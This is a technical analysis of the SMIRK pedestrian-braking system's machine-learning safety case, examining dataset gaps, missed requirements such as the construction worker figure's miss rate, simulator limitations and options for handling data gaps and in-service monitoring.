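When the radar estimates that the car will hit an object within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the contents of the detector's bounding box resemble the training images. If they do, and the detection passes a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

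The argument about children runs as follows.

1. **Hazard:** SMIRK misses a pedestrian and fails to brake. The result could be fatal, although the driver can still brake.
2. **Model requirement:** The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and must work regardless of their size and appearance.
3. **Data requirement:** The data must include every type of pedestrian in the ODD and represent ages fairly.
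4. **Dataset:** The simulator offers eight human figures, one of them a child. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios that vary its speed, direction and distance.
5. **Test result:** SMIRK misses the child in 0.8% of images within 50 m.
6. **Claim:** The detector meets its requirements for children as well.

Two of these links are weak. Borg and colleagues based the 7% limit in the model requirement on an earlier study, not on a tolerable accident rate. They took a related limit, that the detector must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Under AMLAS, however, developers are supposed to start from explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

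The dataset is the other weakness. Borg and colleagues compared the pooled data with Swedish statistics and aimed for a mix close to that of fatal accidents, with more women to reduce gender bias. But they had divided the pedestrian figures among three datasets, with no figure in more than one. The last two columns below result from that division.

| Group | Swedish population | Fatal accidents | All SMIRK data | Development data | Verification data |
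|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and young adults (to 19) | 23% | 12% | 12.5% | 0% | 33% |
| Men | 39% | 57% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Women | 38% | 31% | 37.5% | 33% | 33% |

The total variation distance from fatal accidents is 0.07 for all the data and 0.12 for the development data. AMLAS requires each dataset to meet the data requirements. The development data contain no children, so they fail the requirement to include every type of pedestrian.

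The detector nevertheless recognised the child after training on only three adults. An unfamiliar figure was a harder test than a familiar one, and the result is evidence that the lack of children in the training data did little harm in the simulator. It is weak evidence about children in general, because the test used one boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. The eight detectors studied by Li and colleagues missed 47% of children on average in real street images.

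### Required and achieved rates

The verification data contain 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
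| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

On these data, neither version meets every requirement as written. The detector alone produces too many false positives. Adding the autoencoder solves this but causes too many repeated misses. Borg and colleagues report the rate of repeated misses as a pass because they tested it against a limit of 3%. They do not explain why they used this limit when the requirement allows such misses in at most 1% of sequences.

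The system easily met the two other performance requirements. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the system processed images fast enough.

The detector found a larger share of pedestrians than the table shows, because Borg and colleagues divided by all images within 80 m, including 5,880 without a pedestrian. When only images with pedestrians are counted, it found 99.9% of them on its own and 98.0% with the autoencoder.

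The same mix of images makes the false positive rate look better than it is. About half of the detector's 330 false positives were pyramids, which stand in for objects other than people. The rest were mostly distant children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would be right. The roughly 165 pyramid detections are 0.1% of all images within 80 m but 2.8% of those without a pedestrian. On a real road, most objects that set off the radar might not be people, and the rate per image would then be far higher. A limit for this hazard needs a target distribution that includes the objects a car will meet.

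### The construction worker

The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data. It also rejected many pedestrians, and the number of pedestrians missed within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. Nearly all the additional misses involved one pedestrian figure.

| Figure in the verification data | Misses, detector alone | Misses with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
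| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

These counts cover all distances, and most of the child's misses occurred beyond 80 m, outside the required range. Borg and colleagues list the last row as "males", but the construction worker is the only man in this dataset.

The reported results do not include SMIRK's miss rate for the worker within 50 m, but it can be calculated from other figures. Of the 2,927 misses at that range, 249 involve the child and at most 87 involve the woman, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. Each pedestrian appears in about 29,000 images within 50 m, so SMIRK misses the worker in about 9% of them, which exceeds the 7% limit.

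This failure doesn't show in the average over all three figures, 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they call the "most troublesome slice", but once the autoencoder is applied, that description fits the construction worker better. The autoencoder treats the worker as abnormal, probably because its training data included only three people, all in casual or business clothes.

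Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, under a rule that Borg and colleagues call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". In tests of the complete system, the car still braked for the worker in all four of his scenarios and in four repeats with slightly altered values. Eight successes are too few to show that it brakes for him reliably, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

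These system tests also have gaps. Borg and colleagues chose 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations and say that these cover every pair of values, but six pedestrian figures and five walking directions form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. One of the missing pairs is the worker walking straight towards the car. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios but hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 m away.

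### What the simulator leaves out

Hardly anything varies in the simulated scenes except drifting clouds. This limits the evidence about false alarms most, because the simulated road contains only what a script puts there, while a real country road also has deer, signposts, shadows and scarecrows. Only about 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and the only other object in them is a cylinder. Borg and colleagues set the detector's confidence threshold to give 0.1% false positives on data with cylinders. With cones and spheres, the rate rose to 0.42%.

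The radar is simplified too. All pedestrians return the same signal, and all the geometric shapes return another. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signals could have changed the results. They had earlier found that very similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in two simulators.

SMIRK's developers state that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They expect that its requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, but that the data and deployment stages would change the most. The safety case is therefore useful as a worked example of the argument, but its test results apply only to the simulator.

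### Five claims and their doubts

In a real vehicle, the part of a safety case that compares data with operating conditions rests on five claims.

| Claim | Strongest doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The attributes are the right ones | An attribute that nobody listed changes the error rate | Hazard analysis, reports from test drivers, and a search for common features among failures |
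| The target distribution is credible | Its source covers other roads, hours or years | An independent source for the same ODD, with a range for each share |
| The data match or exceed the target | A small distance hides an empty cell | Counts for every cell, separately for training and test data |
| Each cell performs well enough | The examples are too few or too similar | An upper confidence limit for each cell, below a limit derived from the hazard |
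| The match persists in use | Roads, road users and sensors change | Monitoring in service, with set occasions for a new comparison |

For SMIRK, the simulator's catalogue of figures and objects determined the attributes. This works in the simulator, where nothing else can vary. For real roads, Abrecht and colleagues advise recording in many different situations so that unlisted details enter the data by chance; this cannot happen in a simulator, which contains only details its makers thought of.

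SMIRK's target distribution is open to doubt because it is based on national accident statistics. These presumably include city streets and nights, while SMIRK is for country roads during the day. The statistics also have no category for construction workers, who may be more common beside a country road than among pedestrians killed nationwide.

The number of images makes the performance results seem more certain than they are. The 202,712 verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 scenarios, about 110 images per scenario. The sample for testing how well SMIRK recognises people it has not seen before consists of three pedestrian figures, and SMIRK fails the limit for one of them.

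The safety case depends most on the performance claim. If the true miss rate is below 7% in every cell, it is below 7% for any mix of those cells, even if the target distribution is wrong. Developers can rarely show this for every cell, so they also rely on the data matching operating conditions. They need that match for differences within cells too, such as between a worker in orange and one in grey.

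AMLAS has no separate claim about the target distribution. Developers argue that their data requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them. A doubtful target distribution would undermine the claim that the requirements are sufficient, and a separate claim about the target makes this problem harder to overlook.

### What to do about a gap

Developers who find a gap have six options, and each supports a different claim.

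| Remedy | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | How often the system fails on real examples from the missing cell | Whether other places and people give the same result |
| Synthesise data | How the system performs on generated images | Whether it performs as well on real ones |
| Reweight results | What the average failure rate would be in the operating mix | The failures in the cell itself, which stay the same |
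| Narrow the ODD | That the safety claim no longer covers the condition | Whether the vehicle can recognise the condition and stay out of it |
| Monitor and hand over | That the system detects the condition in time, if tests confirm it | Whether the driver reacts in time |
| Accept the gap | That the remaining risk is tolerable for a stated frequency and severity | Whether the frequency stays that low |

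The choice matters for the construction worker because reweighting would almost hide the problem. If workers were 1% of pedestrians and children 12%, and SMIRK missed all other adults as rarely as the woman, the overall miss rate within 50 m would drop from about 3% to below 0.5%, but the worker would be in as much danger as before.

Adding workers to the training data would address the likely cause. But the simulator has only one worker figure, and if the developers trained SMIRK on it, they could no longer use it to test whether SMIRK recognises unfamiliar workers. They would need new figures in different work clothes, and a real system would need recordings of real roadworks.

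In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins advises narrowing the ODD when developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe in the conditions they first defined. The vehicle must then detect when it is outside the narrower ODD, and either return control to the driver or bring itself to a safe state. A light sensor can detect darkness, but to exclude construction workers the system would have to recognise them, which is the task it fails at. Excluding mapped roadworks would be easier to enforce, but would not cover a worker outside them, such as one walking back to his van.

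Handing over to the driver also has limits. With SMIRK, the driver is already in charge and can brake at any time, so the system does nothing when the autoencoder rejects an object. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 m in the four seconds before a collision. A driver who has come to rely on the system could travel much of that distance before reacting.

AMLAS calls for a written justification if developers accept a gap in the data. One of its examples is a small child running in front of a fast car, which nobody can safely film. The danger of filming explains why the data are missing but does not lower the risk. A sound justification would also include an estimate of how often the situation occurs and other evidence, such as tests with a dummy.

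### After release

After release, changes in the sensors or in the world can mean that the training data no longer matches operating conditions. A new camera appears in the maintenance records, but changes in the world, such as new fashions and technologies, are harder to notice because data sorted into old categories may not show them.

For example, suppose electric scooter riders grow from none to 5% of the people a car encounters. If annotators count them as pedestrians, the share of pedestrians stays the same and the distance between dataset and operation remains zero. But a rider at 20 km/h is faster than anyone in SMIRK's data, where the top speed is 4 m/s (about 14 km/h).

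The safety standard ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor automated driving systems in the field and look for new risks. Part of this monitoring can happen in the vehicle. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for a car that parks itself. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and uses a fault tree to trace it back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, combines these conditions with evidence about the data and the detector. While the car is moving, the network uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

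Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees to learn the limits of the ODD from simulated drives. Engineers need to check such limits because the learned rules can conflict. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one printed rule places every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain. A car at 60 km/h in light rain would therefore be both inside and outside the ODD.

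Like the monitor by Salvi and colleagues, this one depends on attributes that people have named. It can register rain but not a scooter, because its only categories of road user are drivers and pedestrians. Measures of familiarity, such as the affinity score that Christensen and colleagues proposed in 2026, do not need named attributes, although that score still depends on which measurements go into it. SMIRK's autoencoder works on the image itself and can flag something new without a name for it, but the case of the construction worker shows the danger of treating everything unfamiliar as harmless.

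What an image monitor can detect also depends on which part of the image it receives. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. It detected nightfall and heavy fog but could not distinguish a cone from a pedestrian, because the background dominated. They solved this problem by giving it only the contents of the detector's box. The final version may therefore no longer detect nightfall, although daylight is a condition of SMIRK's ODD and AMLAS requires developers to monitor such assumptions in operation. A separate light sensor would detect the loss of daylight.

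To find new kinds of road user, people have to review recordings from service. If a new type of vehicle appears in one encounter out of 200, a team that reviews 600 randomly chosen, independent encounters has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The reviewers need an "other" category, or they will label the vehicle as an existing type. If the developers then retrain the detector, under AMLAS they repeat the deployment stage for the new version, including the integration tests.
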